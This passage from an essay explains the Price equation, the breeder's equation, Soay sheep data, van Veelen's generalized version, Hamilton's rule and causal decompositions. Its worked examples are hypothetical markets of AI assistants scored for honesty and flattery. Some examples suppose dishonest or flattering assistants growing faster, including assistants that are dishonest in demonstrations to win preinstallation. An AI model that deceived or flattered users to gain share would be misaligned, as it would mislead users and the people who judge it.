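His smallest example has two individuals. The first has trait value 0 and is equally likely to leave no descendants or one. The second has trait value 1 and is equally likely to leave one or two. The mean trait starts at 0.5. In two of the four equally likely outcomes, the first individual leaves no descendants and the mean rises to 1. In another, each leaves one descendant and the mean stays at 0.5. In the last, the first leaves one and the second leaves two, so the mean is 2/3. The average change is 7/24, or about 0.292. Using expected fitness (0.5 for the first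 individual and 1.5 for the second) gives 0.25, which is correct only for an infinitely large population.

Rice therefore replaces relative fitness with Ω, the expected value of w/w̄ on condition that the population does not die out. If offspring copy their parents exactly, the expected change in the mean is Cov(z, Ω). When members' fortunes are independent of one another, this is approximately

Cov(z, ŵ)/H − Cov(z, Var(w))/(N × E(w̄)²)

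plus smaller terms. Here ŵ is expected fitness, N is the number of members, and H is the harmonic mean of the possible values of w̄, an average that gives extra weight to low values. Chance makes H smaller and so amplifies selection. The second part of the formula pulls the population towards types whose fitness varies little.

That pull can be stronger than selection. Rice considers a type with an expected fitness of 1.04 and a large variance, competing with a type whose fitness is always 1. Suppose the risky type leaves two descendants with probability 0.52 and none with probability 0.48, which gives the mean and variance he uses. If there is one individual of each type, the safe type then makes up the whole population with probability 0.48 and a third of it with probability 0.52. The safe type's expected share rises from 0.5 to 0.65, although its expected fitness is lower.

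Rice's full equation adds terms for offspring that differ from their parents. One of these, which has no counterpart in Price's version, measures whether a parent that happens to have more offspring than expected also has different offspring, as when a bird with an unusually large brood feeds each chick less. A market would show a similar effect if an assistant unexpectedly gained users and was then retrained on their feedback.

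These effects of chance almost vanish in a large population of independent members, but they remain if the same event hits every member of a type at once, because a large N then doesn't average them out. AI markets seem closer to the second case. An outage, a lawsuit or a bad update affects all of a model's users on the same day, so a forecast based only on expected growth could be wrong even in a market with millions of users.

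### The breeder's equation

Biologists have nearly a century of experience with one closed version of the Price equation. Animal and plant breeders use it to predict how far a trait will move if they choose which individuals may reproduce:

R = h²S

R is the response, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. S is the selection differential, the average of the selected parents minus the average of the whole population before selection. h² is the heritability, the fraction of the variation in the trait that comes from genes whose effects add up. If a flock averages 60 kg, the farmer breeds from animals that average 70 kg, and heritability is 0.3, the lambs should grow up to average 63 kg.

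The selection differential, S, is the selection term of the Price equation. A forecast also requires an assumption about transmission, that parents who differ from the average by some amount have offspring who differ from it, on average, by the heritability, h², times that amount. The transmission term is then −(1 − h²)S, and adding it to S gives h²S, the predicted change in the average over one generation. Forecasting many generations also requires h² and S to stay constant or change in a known way.

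Hunter, Ashraf and colleagues (2022), in *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait*, write that the equation usually estimates the response to selection reasonably accurately when people select on a single trait in breeding or laboratory experiments. The response is much harder to predict in wild populations. For example, O'Sullivan, Aykanat and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population*, found no evolution in a heritable trait of wild Atlantic salmon despite apparent selection on it.

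The breeder's equation has also had successes. A review, *Climate change and mammals*, reports that it predicted that red squirrels would give birth 0.6 days earlier per generation, and that the estimated genetic change was 0.8 days. But other evolutionary biologists later criticised the method used to estimate the 0.8 days, which weakens the agreement as evidence. Predicted changes are also often too small to check easily. In *Micro-evolutionary response of spring migration timing in a wild seabird*, the equation predicted that the birds' arrival date would move forward by about three-quarters of a day over 27 years.

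Hunter and colleagues list four reasons why predictions of evolution can fail in the wild. The trait may share genes with other traits under selection that nobody measured. Heritability may vary with the environment, and so may the strength of selection. Or the genes may respond as predicted while a change in living conditions pushes the visible trait the other way. A breeder controls most of these things by choosing parents on the trait alone and keeping the animals in similar conditions. *Environmental Coupling of Selection and Heritability Limits Evolution* examines selection and heritability together in wild sheep across good and bad conditions, because both can change from year to year.

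### A test on the Soay sheep of St Kilda

Those sheep belong to a small feral breed on the Scottish island of Hirta, where biologists have followed individuals since 1985. Larger sheep survive better and have more lambs, and size is partly heritable. The breeder's equation therefore predicts that the sheep would get larger, but they got smaller during the study.

*The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution* (Morrissey, Parker and colleagues, 2012) compares the breeder's equation with Robertson's secondary theorem of selection, named after the Alan Robertson who published a covariance formula before Price. The theorem, also called the Robertson–Price identity, sets the change in a trait's average equal to the covariance between relative fitness and the genetic part of the trait. Because it uses this genetic covariance directly, it does not matter why large sheep have more lambs. The breeder's equation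 starts from the covariance between visible size and fitness and assumes that size itself causes all of that covariance.

The team used 4,337 weight measurements from 1,829 sheep and 4,618 leg measurements from 2,206 sheep, along with smaller samples of horn length and scrotal circumference in males. They built a family tree by identifying the mothers of 4,373 lambs from observation and the fathers of 2,253, mainly from genetic markers. They measured fitness in 1,107 females and 1,007 males as the number of lambs a sheep had in its lifetime, divided by the average for its sex. With the family tree, a statistical model can separate genetic from other variation based on how much more relatives resemble each other than unrelated sheep do. The table gives the predicted change per generation, with standard errors.

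| Trait | Breeder's equation | Secondary theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | +0.57 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.41 |
| Hind leg length (mm) | +1.58 ± 0.53 | −1.09 ± 1.28 |
| Horn length (mm) | +12.2 ± 5.3 | +12.6 ± 9.1 |
| Scrotal circumference (mm) | +1.6 ± 1.3 | +4.9 ± 4.1 |

For weight and leg length, the breeder's equation predicts growth and the secondary theorem predicts no change or a slight decrease. The standard errors are large, so Morrissey and colleagues also tested the assumption behind the breeder's equation. If size alone explains why larger sheep have more lambs, an extra kilogram should go with the same gain in fitness whether it comes from genes or from a lasting environmental effect, such as good grazing. For leg length, the gains clearly differed (p = 0.0006). For weight, the result was borderline (p = 0.048) and would not remain significant after correcting for testing several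 traits. For horn length, there was no sign of a difference.

Adding variables to a fitness model does not necessarily improve the forecast. Morrissey and colleagues also tried a version of the breeder's equation that includes all four traits. Its forecasts for weight and leg length were still positive, at 0.55 kg and 1.39 mm, and its forecast for horn length fell to 5.5 mm, further from the secondary theorem's figure than before. They suspect that the error in modelling selection on leg length affected the horn forecast through the genetic correlation between the two traits.

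The secondary theorem does not explain why size fails to evolve, as Morrissey and colleagues acknowledge. Well-fed sheep might be both larger and more fertile, or selection on some other trait might cancel the benefit of size. A later analysis of the same population, *An early-life survival and reproductive trade-off shapes selection on body size*, investigates why by separating the effect that a lamb's mass has through early pregnancy from its other effects. The theorem is also not dynamically sufficient. The researchers needed the lifetime records of one set of sheep to estimate one generation of change, and they would need a new covariance to forecast the next.

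Hunter and colleagues later studied sheep from the same population born up to 2015, and used genetic markers to estimate each animal's breeding value, the contribution of its genes to its weight. Between 1990 and 2015 breeding values rose by about 0.011 kg a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.001 to 0.020. They think a response to selection is a more likely explanation than chance, but they can't rule out chance. The breeder's equation therefore probably predicted the direction of the genetic change correctly, but it greatly overestimated the size. Even if a sheep generation lasted ten years, breeding values would rise by only 0.11 kg per generation, a fifth of the predicted 0.57 kg. That increase is well within the secondary theorem's margin of error.

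The average weight of adult sheep fell by 0.067 kg a year over the whole study. Hunter and colleagues attribute much of the earlier decline to better survival among small sheep, perhaps because harsh winters had become rarer and the grass grew better. To predict the sheep's actual weight, someone would also have had to forecast the winters and the grass.

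## How the coefficients depend on the assumed fitness model

The breeder's equation gave a poor forecast for the Soay sheep partly because it treated the whole association between size and fitness as an effect of size. Even when the trait is the only thing that affects fitness, a slope can mislead if the analyst fits a straight line to a curved relation.

The slope form of the Price equation writes the selection term as β × Var(z)/w̄. This formula is an identity, so it holds even if fitness has nothing to do with the trait, but β is easily misread as the gain in fitness from one more unit of the trait. Van Veelen, who had long criticized the equation as a tautology, argued in *The problem with the price equation* (2020) that the slope has no meaningful interpretation unless one restricts the shape of the fitness model.

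The three AI assistants show the problem on a small scale. The slope of growth on honesty was −0.580, and it moved to −0.568 when the shares were equal, although no assistant's score or growth factor had changed. It moved because the three points don't lie on a line. Between C and B, growth falls by 0.50 per unit of honesty, and between B and A it falls by 0.67. The fitted line is a compromise between the two, and the shares determine the compromise. A quadratic curve passes through all three points:

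w = 1.471 − 0.310z − 0.238z²

The model's coefficients don't depend on the shares. But the coefficient of honesty is now −0.310 instead of −0.580, although both figures come from the same three assistants.

### One identity for every fitness model

The quadratic has its own version of the Price equation, and so does almost any other curve, as van Veelen showed in *The Generalized Price Equation* (2024). The proof needs only the method of least squares. Suppose an analyst picks a fitness model of the form

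ŵᵢ = α + β₁zᵢ + any other terms

and chooses the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors, Σ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ)², as small as possible. (If members have unequal shares, the shares serve as weights in every sum.) At the minimum, a small change in any coefficient makes no difference to the sum, so the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero. For the constant α this gives

Σwᵢ = Σŵᵢ

and for β₁ it gives

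Σzᵢwᵢ = Σzᵢŵᵢ

The model may be wrong about every individual member, but these two totals always come out right. The covariance of fitness and trait depends on fitness only through the same two totals. Replacing actual fitness with fitted fitness therefore leaves it unchanged:

Cov(ŵ, z) = Cov(w, z)

If the other terms are powers of the trait, writing out the left-hand side gives the Generalized Price equation in regression form:

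w̄Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Cov(z, z²) + β₃Cov(z, z³) + … + E(wΔz)

Keeping only the first term gives Price's slope form. Adding the second gives a different equation, usually with a different β₁, that is also true of all possible data. For the three assistants, the quadratic version splits the covariance into −0.0223 (−0.310 × 0.0721) and −0.0195 (−0.238 × 0.0818), which add up to −0.0418, the same covariance as before.

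No version of the Price equation can be wrong. Defenders often recommend the equation for this reason, but it doesn't favor the version with the straight line over the others. Van Veelen proposes choosing between versions the way statisticians choose between models, by asking which fitness model the data support. He calls a version meaningful only if its fitness model matches the process that produced the data. By that standard, nobody can say whether −0.580 or −0.310 is the meaningful figure, because a quadratic will pass through any three points with different scores.

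Traits with only two values are an exception. If z is either 0 or 1, then z² equals z, and every polynomial in z reduces to a straight line. The earlier forecasts for a market with two types of assistant therefore don't have this problem, as long as a type's growth doesn't depend on how common it is.

### Two artificial datasets

The true fitness model is known when the data are invented. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen started with 27,500 parents, 2,500 at each trait score z from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. He generated two datasets, with an expected 1 + z offspring per parent in the first and 1 + z² in the second. The actual numbers of offspring followed a binomial distribution. Offspring copied their parents exactly, so the transmission term was zero. He fitted a straight line and a quadratic to each dataset.

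| Expected offspring | Fitted model | Coefficient of z (true value) | Coefficient of z² (true value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + z | Linear | 0.982 (1) | none (0) |
| 1 + z | Quadratic | 0.998 (1) | −0.016 (0) |
| 1 + z² | Linear | 0.984 (0) | none (1) |
| 1 + z² | Quadratic | 0.040 (0) | 0.944 (1) |

The Price-like equation holds exactly in all four rows. In the third row, however, the slope is 0.984 even though the true linear coefficient is 0. That slope is almost the same as the 0.982 in the first row, where the linear model is correct. Someone who saw only these two slopes would conclude that the trait affects fitness in the same way in both populations.

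If a population is symmetrical around its mean, the best straight line through the curve z² has a slope of twice the mean. The mean here was 0.5, so the expected slope was 1, and the difference between that and the fitted 0.984 is due to chance. The slope depends as much on where the parents' trait values happened to lie as on how the trait affects fitness.

Including an unnecessary term did little harm. The quadratic fitted to the linear data had a z² coefficient close to zero, and an analyst using statistical tests would drop the term. This is partly because there were 27,500 parents, spread over the whole range of scores. A market with a dozen assistants, most of them scoring between 0.6 and 0.9, could give very uncertain estimates of both coefficients and little evidence about how an assistant scoring 0.1 would do.

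### Carrying a slope forward

Suppose that fitness is always 1 + z². Writing each score as the mean plus a deviation shows what slope an analyst will find:

β = Cov(z, z²)/Var(z) = 2z̄ + μ₃/Var(z)

The lopsidedness, μ₃, is zero in a symmetrical population. If half of a population scores 0.1 and half scores 0.3, the mean is 0.2 and the slope is 0.4. If half scores 0.7 and half scores 0.9, the mean is 0.8 and the slope is 1.6. Both populations have a variance of 0.01 and the same rule for turning scores into fitness. An analyst who measured the slope in the first population and applied it to the second would predict a selection term of 0.004/1.65, or 0.0024, instead of the correct 0.0097.

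The error can also build up within a single market. Suppose three assistants have flattery scores (z) of 0, 0.5 and 1 and initially hold 50, 45 and 5 per cent of use, so mean flattery is 0.275. Each assistant's use grows by a factor of w = 1 + z² per period. An analyst fits a straight line to the first period's growth, gets w = 0.968 + 0.709z, and uses it for every later period.

| Periods from now | Mean flattery, true curve | Mean flattery, fitted line |
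|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| 2 | 0.393 | 0.383 |
| 5 | 0.658 | 0.541 |
| 10 | 0.954 | 0.755 |

Least squares guarantees that the first row agrees, so the agreement is no evidence for the line. The underlying populations already differ. The line gives the most flattering assistant a growth factor of 1.68 instead of 2, and a share of 7.2 per cent after one period instead of 8.6. It also overstates the growth of the middle assistant. The two errors cancel in the mean for the first period, but after that the forecast falls behind the true mean. If the analyst fitted a new line after ten periods, its slope would be 1.33.

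*The general version of Hamilton's rule* treats a changing slope, like the changing growth disadvantage under frequency dependence, as a sign of misspecification, meaning that the fitness model has the wrong shape. This is easy to mistake for dynamic insufficiency. In the flattery market, however, the formula 1 + z² and the starting shares are enough to calculate every later period, and the coefficients of the correct formula never change.

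The distinction is useful because dynamic insufficiency calls for another assumption about the population, whereas misspecification calls for a better fitness model. With enough assistants, an analyst could check for misspecification before forecasting by fitting one line to the low scorers and another to the high scorers. Clearly different slopes would be evidence against a single straight line.

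### Where each side is right

Gardner answers that the slope form does not assume a linear relation, because selection responds only to additive effects, the part of the relation that a straight line captures.

He is right about the change in the mean over one period. The flattery market's mean rises from 0.275 to 0.328, the line gives that figure exactly, and knowing the curve would not improve it. Van Veelen doesn't dispute this. But the additive part depends on the population as well as the trait, which is why the same curve has an additive part of 0.4 in one population and 1.6 in another. Anyone who wants to know how much fitness an assistant would gain from a slightly higher score, or what selection will do once the population has changed, needs the curve. Van Veelen is right about those questions, provided the curve reflects cause and effect.

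Gardner's answer is also limited to the mean. The change in the variance depends on how fitness covaries with squared distance from the mean, and a straight-line fitness model can get that wrong even in the first period. This happened in the flattery market, where the line gave extreme scores too small a share of the next population.

The same argument came up in the reviews that the journal *eLife* published of van Veelen's paper, *The general version of Hamilton's rule*. One referee wrote that van Veelen had mistaken an exact result for a linear approximation and was trying to improve the fit of something already correct. Van Veelen replied that he had never called it an approximation, and that the referee had answered his claim using a different sense of "general". The standard equation is general because it holds for all data, whereas his version is general because it allows fitness models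 of many shapes. A second referee, who had other criticisms, agreed with van Veelen on this.

Only the regression form is a true generalisation of Price's equation. The second referee pointed out that the covariance form with fitted fitness is not really more general, because it holds in exactly the same cases as Price's. Van Veelen agreed but kept the name for lack of a better one.

Their more serious disagreement was about what the coefficients are for. The referee proposed to treat them as descriptive statistics, which only summarise one set of data. To predict or explain anything, a researcher would then have to follow the ordinary rules of statistical inference, including choosing a justified model. Van Veelen objected that calculating descriptive statistics is only a routine step before the real empirical work.

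The referee is too strict here. Someone may legitimately want to know only how much of last year's fall in honesty came from changes in market share, and the selection term gives that amount. But the covariance is enough for this, so a purely descriptive user never needs the slope β. People usually write down β because they want to say something about how the trait affects fitness, and then the referee's rule requires them to justify assuming that fitness is linear in the trait.

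Having data on the whole population doesn't remove this requirement. Van Veelen gives the example of a doctor who has records of everyone born in the UK with a certain genetic disorder over several years. If the disorder is so rare that the records cover only a handful of people, the doctor can infer little from them about a new patient's chance of reaching adulthood.

The referee also doubted that real populations have a "true model" at all. A biologist can accept this and still reject a straight line that misses an obvious bend. Van Veelen answered that statisticians need the idea of a process that generates the data, and that anyone who distrusts polynomials doesn't have to choose any of his equations. The doubt doesn't arise in theoretical work, because the modeller wrote the fitness formula and knows its shape. *The group selection-inclusive fitness equivalence claim* particularly criticizes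 the use of regression in that setting. Statisticians use regression to average away noise, but theorists who use the Price equation often have no noise to remove, so they are only fitting a straight line to a curve.

### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule, rb > c, is the Price equation combined with a fitness model in which an animal's own helping and its partner's helping have separate, additive effects. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's fitness by 0.1 and raises its partner's by 0.3, but that two helpers who meet each gain a further 0.2. If animals pair at random, r is zero and helping spreads only when helpers make up more than half of the population. Regression on the two separate effects gives values of b and c for which the rule still gets the direction of change right. But c is 0.05 when a quarter of the animals help and −0.05 when three quarters do, so the "cost" of helping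 becomes a gain although the effects of helping have not changed. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* adds a term for the joint effect, as David Queller had suggested in 1985. The rule becomes rb + r₂b₂ > c, where b₂ is the extra 0.2 and r₂ is (1 − r)p + r, with p the share of helpers. Now c stays at 0.1, b at 0.3 and b₂ at 0.2, and only r and r₂ depend on the population. Van Veelen points out that a regression on the animal's own behaviour alone would also get the direction right. Biologists don't use that simpler rule for social behaviour because it hides why helping spreads, and he thinks the same objection applies to the classical rule when helpers have a joint effect. So no experiment can show whether Hamilton's rule, with b and c calculated by regression, is true. An experiment can show which version fits a given behaviour, and van Veelen says that all twelve tests of the rule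 in a 2014 review addressed the wrong question.

### How much the richer models deliver

The mathematician Benjamin Allen, in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025), welcomes van Veelen's framework because it lets biologists choose a model that suits the case. His example is a helpful behaviour that does most good in moderate amounts. A straight line fitted to such data might show almost no benefit, whereas a quadratic would show the peak. But he adds that the framework, like the linear method, does not predict the outcome of selection, because the analyst needs to know the number of offspring before fitting a model.

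This is true of the period that supplies the data. In later periods, the coefficients of a well-chosen fitness model, unlike the single slope, can stay the same while the population changes. The analyst still has to work out the new population and assume that the conditions behind the coefficients will last.

The first *eLife* referee thought the paper might help reconcile the two camps, since a leading critic of inclusive fitness was now proposing a version of it. But the referee doubted that field biologists could estimate so many parameters. They rarely estimate all the parameters of even the standard rule. A model with linear and quadratic effects of both partners' behaviour, plus a joint effect, has five coefficients besides the constant, and a biologist would have to estimate them from animals whose number of offspring also depends heavily on luck.

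## When a covariance shows a cause

A fitness model can have the right form and still misrepresent a trait's effect on fitness. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), a treatment of the Price equation, lists three possible reasons for a covariance between a trait and fitness. The trait may affect fitness, fitness may affect the trait, or another factor may affect both.

Three different causes could produce a market in which dishonest assistants grow faster. Users might prefer dishonest answers. Fast growth might leave developers too busy to test for honesty. Or big advertising-funded companies might build less honest assistants and also be better at getting them onto people's phones. Statisticians call this last case confounding. The selection term is the same in all three cases if the shares, scores and growth factors are the same.

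### Honesty and distribution

Suppose an assistant's use grows by a factor of 1.2 per period if it has wide distribution, for example because it comes preinstalled on phones, and stays constant otherwise. Honesty has no effect on growth, but most of the widely distributed assistants happen to be dishonest.

| | Narrow distribution | Wide distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% of use | 10% of use |
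| Dishonest | 10% of use | 40% of use |
| Growth factor | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If honest assistants have z = 1 and the others have z = 0, mean honesty is 0.5 and mean fitness is 1.1. The average of fitness times honesty is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.52, so the covariance is 0.52 − 1.1 × 0.5 = −0.03. The selection term is −0.03/1.1, or −0.027, and the honest share falls from 50 to 47.3 per cent.

Honest assistants grow by an average factor of 1.04 and dishonest ones by 1.16, which gives a slope of −0.12. But anyone who reads −0.12 as the effect of honesty will give developers bad advice, because an honest assistant with narrow distribution would still grow by a factor of 1.0 if its developer made it dishonest. A misspecified curve can't explain this error, because a straight line always fits a trait with only two values.

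The share of honest assistants stops falling at 20 per cent, because the share of narrowly distributed assistants shrinks towards zero and a fifth of the widely distributed ones are honest. A forecast that kept the average growth factors at 1.04 and 1.16 would also wrongly predict that honest assistants eventually disappear.

| Periods from now | Actual honest share | Forecast from the average growth factors |
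|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| 5 | 37.2% | 36.7% |
| 10 | 28.3% | 25.1% |
| 20 | 21.5% | 10.1% |
| Long run | 20% | 0% |

An analyst who has recorded distribution can avoid both mistakes by comparing assistants with the same distribution. Among these, honest and dishonest assistants grow equally fast. A regression on both distribution and honesty gives the same result, with a coefficient of 0.2 for wide distribution and zero for honesty.

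Even comparing only assistants with the same distribution can mislead, because it assumes that honesty doesn't affect distribution. Suppose phone makers choose which assistants to preinstall after a demonstration, and dishonest assistants do better in demonstrations. The table could look the same, but an honest assistant would have a 20 per cent chance of wide distribution and a dishonest one an 80 per cent chance. A developer who made an assistant dishonest before the demonstration would then raise its expected growth factor from 1.04 to 1.16, and the comparison would miss this effect.

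If the phone makers never reconsider their choices, the honest share still levels off at 20 per cent. The forecast is therefore correct whether or not dishonesty helps an assistant grow, so someone could predict the market perfectly and still be wrong about what a developer or regulator could change.

### What would have happened without selection

Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only if we assume a causal model. They use the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between "selection for" a trait, where differences in the trait cause differences in fitness, and "selection of" a trait, where the trait is only correlated with fitness. In the first distribution example, there is selection for wide distribution and selection of dishonesty, which spreads although it does not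 itself increase fitness.

Okasha and Otsuka show that even people who only want to talk about selection in the weaker sense need causal assumptions if they want to know how much of a change is *due to* selection, because this depends on what would have happened without it.

In the earlier example where only assistant A was retrained, mean honesty rose by 0.007. Without the retraining it would have fallen by 0.037, so retraining made a difference of +0.044. If the three assistants had grown equally fast, retraining would have raised mean honesty by 0.050, to 0.720, so selection made a difference of −0.043.

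These two differences add up to +0.001 instead of +0.007. Writing the Price equation with three terms shows why:

Δz̄ = Cov(u, z) + Cov(u, Δz) + E(Δz)

For the three assistants, the terms are −0.037, −0.006 and +0.050. The difference made by selection is the sum of the first two terms, and that made by retraining is the sum of the last two. Both include the middle term, which is negative because the retrained assistant was also the slowest to grow. The two valid splits described earlier add up to the right total because the middle term is assigned to only one side in each.

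So the two differences add up to the total change only if fitness is uncorrelated with the change between parent and successor. Okasha and Otsuka think this is plausible for mutation and for random variation in which genes get passed on. It is less plausible for genes that get into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm, because such genes often reduce survival.

The calculation also assumes that equalising growth would leave the retraining unchanged. Okasha and Otsuka consider the biological version of this assumption realistic, since an organism's number of offspring doesn't normally alter its genes or how faithfully it transmits them. The assumption is harder to accept in a market. If developers retrain their assistants on feedback from new users, equal growth would have changed the retraining, and mean honesty would not have been 0.720.

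A member that leaves no successors adds a further complication. Suppose C's developer withdraws it from the market, A and B grow by factors of 1.0 and 1.2 as before, and retraining adds 0.05 to both their scores. Mean honesty rises from 0.670 to 0.824. To find the difference made by selection, the analyst has to decide what would have happened to C's score if C had stayed and all three assistants had grown equally fast.

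Price set the change to zero for a member without successors. On that convention, mean honesty without selection would have been 0.710, so selection made a difference of 0.114. If retraining would have raised C's score by 0.05 too, the mean without selection would have been 0.720 and the difference is 0.104. The standard Price equation is true either way, because it multiplies C's change by a growth factor of zero. Okasha and Otsuka think that using the change C would have had is right for causal questions, although nobody can observe how a withdrawn product would have changed.

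### Describing, explaining and predicting

Researchers often draw a causal model as a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Okasha and Otsuka's basic diagram has one arrow from a parent's trait to its fitness and another from the parent's trait to the trait of its successors. Other causes also affect each variable. There is no arrow from fitness to either trait. From this diagram they obtain

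Δz̄ = Cov(u, z) × h² + Cov(ε_w, ε_z′) + E(Δz)

where h² is the slope of successors' traits on parents' traits, and ε_w and ε_z′ stand for the other causes of fitness and of successors' traits. If the last two terms are zero, this is the breeder's equation. Its failure with the Soay sheep is a warning about relying on such a model without testing it.

In this model, a hypothetical intervention could change selection without changing heritability, or the reverse, so each corresponds to a separate process. But it makes no sense to ask which contributed more to the response, because the equation multiplies them, and the response is zero if either is zero.

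This separation can disappear under a different diagram. Okasha and Otsuka imagine a gene that increases fertility but also makes animals move to a high-radiation area. The radiation kills some of them and causes mutations in the offspring of others, so the move affects both fitness and inheritance. A biologist could still calculate every term in the formula, but the terms would no longer represent separate processes. Okasha and Otsuka conclude that no causal decomposition is correct for all populations.

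They use the money in a purse to illustrate the difference between describing and explaining. Sorting the money into coins and notes only describes it. Splitting a change into selection and transmission looks like the same kind of sorting, but people usually want to know how much each one contributed, which is more like asking where the money came from. Explaining a change this way requires knowing what would have happened without one of the sources.

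Predicting or explaining a change means applying what we learned in one situation to another, which works only if some mechanism stays the same in both. Okasha and Otsuka call this assumption invariance. In the first distribution example, the growth factors of 1.0 for narrow distribution and 1.2 for wide distribution are invariant. But the honest assistants' average factor rises from 1.04 towards 1.2 as the narrowly distributed ones lose share, so the forecast based on 1.04 fails.

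The breeder's equation almost never matches a recorded change exactly, because in a finite population the other causes of fitness and inheritance are never perfectly uncorrelated. Breeders still find it useful because it predicts what should happen if its assumptions are roughly true. The Price equation always matches the recorded change, but it doesn't show what will stay the same.

Okasha and Otsuka are cautious about treating a covariance as evidence of a cause, because a covariance can arise without a direct effect and can be zero despite one. Suppose that honesty reduces an assistant's growth factor by 0.1 from a baseline of 1, and wide distribution raises it by 0.2. If three quarters of honest assistants have wide distribution and only a quarter of dishonest ones do, both types grow by an average factor of 1.05. The covariance between honesty and growth is then zero, even though honesty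 reduces growth. Okasha and Otsuka recommend stating a causal model first and treating the covariance as an estimate of something in that model, so that researchers can test the model's other implications.

### Glymour's objections

In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, the philosopher Clark Glymour (2026) criticises Okasha and Otsuka's causal account of the equation. He argues that they suggest applying the equation where latent common causes make the effects impossible to estimate, and then ignore this problem for the sake of "simplicity". He also considers their use of counterfactuals poorly justified, and thinks that partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side give a better causal account.

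A latent common cause is one that nobody has recorded. Okasha and Otsuka's formula has a term for such causes, Cov(ε_w, ε_z′), but they set it to zero for simplicity and leave it out of most of their analysis. In the distribution example, an analyst who knew only each assistant's honesty and the average growth of each type could not rule out an effect of zero or −0.12. An effect of +0.05 would also fit if wide distribution raised the growth factor by about 0.28 instead of 0.2. Data on more assistants would not help unless it recorded how widely each one was distributed.

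A hidden common cause does not refute Okasha and Otsuka's main claim. They argue that the terms have a causal meaning *if* a certain model is true, and a hidden common cause would make that model false. The objection is stronger against their advice to treat covariances as estimates, because following it requires some reason to think that no important common cause is missing, and market data seldom provide one.

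The objection about counterfactuals also has some merit. Okasha and Otsuka calculate the effect of removing selection by giving every member the same fitness. They acknowledge that other changes would also bring the covariance to zero, such as rearranging which members have which growth factors, and they choose equal fitness because it is the smallest change that is sure to remove selection. But a regulator estimating a policy's effect has to consider what that policy would change. For example, a rule that gave every assistant the same access to phones would remove the fall in honesty in the first distribution example, while a rule against dishonest answers might leave all the growth factors unchanged.

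With partial derivatives, we don't have to imagine a world without selection. A partial derivative is the rate at which a result changes when one quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the original market of three assistants, A ends the period with 43.9 per cent of use, so raising the score of A's successor by 0.01 raises mean honesty by about 0.0044. The overlap between selection and retraining is also negligible for such small changes, because it is the product of two small quantities.

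But keeping the other quantities fixed is also a causal assumption. If some users leave A because it has become more honest, the effect on mean honesty will differ from 0.0044, and calculating the difference requires a fitness model. Derivatives may well be better than Okasha and Otsuka's counterfactuals for judging small changes, but we still need to know which variables affect which.

### Frank and the wage gap

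Frank starts from a regression instead of a causal diagram. Suppose an outcome depends on a predictor with slope b, and the average value of the predictor is x̄. If two groups have the same intercept, the difference between their average outcomes is

bΔx̄ + x̄′Δb

where b belongs to the first group and x̄′ to the second. This is the product rule from which he also derived the Price equation. If the groups have different intercepts, the difference between them counts as part of the second term.

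Economists call this the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition and developed it to study wage discrimination. For example, suppose people in one group average 14 years of education and earn $2 an hour plus $1.50 for each year, or $23 on average. People in a second group average 12 years and earn $2 plus $1.25 for each year, or $17. Of the $6 gap, $3 comes from the second group having two fewer years of education, valued at the first group's rate. The other $3 comes from the second group earning 25 cents less for each of its 12 years.

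According to Frank, this split becomes a causal claim only if one treats the slopes as effects and chooses a "what if". Treating $1.50 as an effect means believing that another year of education would raise a person's pay by that amount. The "what if" might be that employers reward the second group's education at the first group's rate. The second group's average pay would then rise from $17 to $20, and an economist might attribute the $3 difference to discrimination.

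The geneticist R. A. Fisher used the same algebra for a different purpose. His fundamental theorem of natural selection concerns how much mean fitness changes because gene frequencies change, if the average effect of each gene stays the same. Fisher therefore cared about the first term, whereas economists often care more about the second. Frank thinks Fisher's focus on the first term explains much of the long disagreement over the theorem, because many readers wanted the total change in mean fitness, which that term doesn't give.

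The Oaxaca–Blinder method explains why dishonest assistants grow faster on average than honest ones in the first distribution example (1.16 versus 1.04). Wide distribution adds 0.2 to growth for both types, but the share that has it is 0.8 for dishonest assistants and 0.2 for honest ones. The difference in distribution therefore accounts for 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12, which is the whole gap.

This is the right answer if honesty doesn't affect distribution. If assistants win wide distribution by being dishonest in demonstrations, the 0.12 is an effect of dishonesty, although the method attributes it to distribution. Wage studies can have the same problem. If discrimination kept people in the second group out of college, part of the $3 attributed to education is an effect of discrimination.

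Frank notes that economists have spent decades studying when the method supports causal conclusions, how much the results depend on the choice of predictors, and which group to use as the reference. For example, using the second group's rate for education would split the $6 into $2.50 and $3.50. Frank argues that what economists have learned applies to every decomposition of this kind, including Fisher's.

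Frank calls the added causal assumptions simple, and he thinks studies such as Okasha and Otsuka's use elaborate methods to reach a point that follows from the product rule. The assumptions are simple to write down, but it is much harder to find out whether they are true of a particular market, and the product rule doesn't help with that.

A slope can also fail to match an experiment when there are no hidden causes. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) compares the regression's measure of the cost of helping with the result of a hypothetical experiment that turns a randomly chosen non-helper into a helper. If each helper with a helping partner gains an extra 0.2 in the earlier population of twenty animals, the paper's formulas give a regression cost of zero. But switching a non-helper raises its fitness by 0.1 if its partner helps and lowers it by 0.1 otherwise.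 Only a fifth of the non-helpers have a helping partner, so the average change is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.06.

Turning a random helper into a non-helper also lowers its fitness by 0.06, because four fifths of helpers have a helping partner and would lose the extra gain. Okasha and Martens describe a partial solution based on an argument of Fisher's. If the experimenter chose which non-helpers to switch so that half had helping partners, the pairing pattern would stay the same by Fisher's measure, and the average effect of switching them would match the regression. The zero is therefore the result of a possible experiment, though probably not the one most people have in mind when they ask how much fitness a helper loses by helping.

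### Selection between firms

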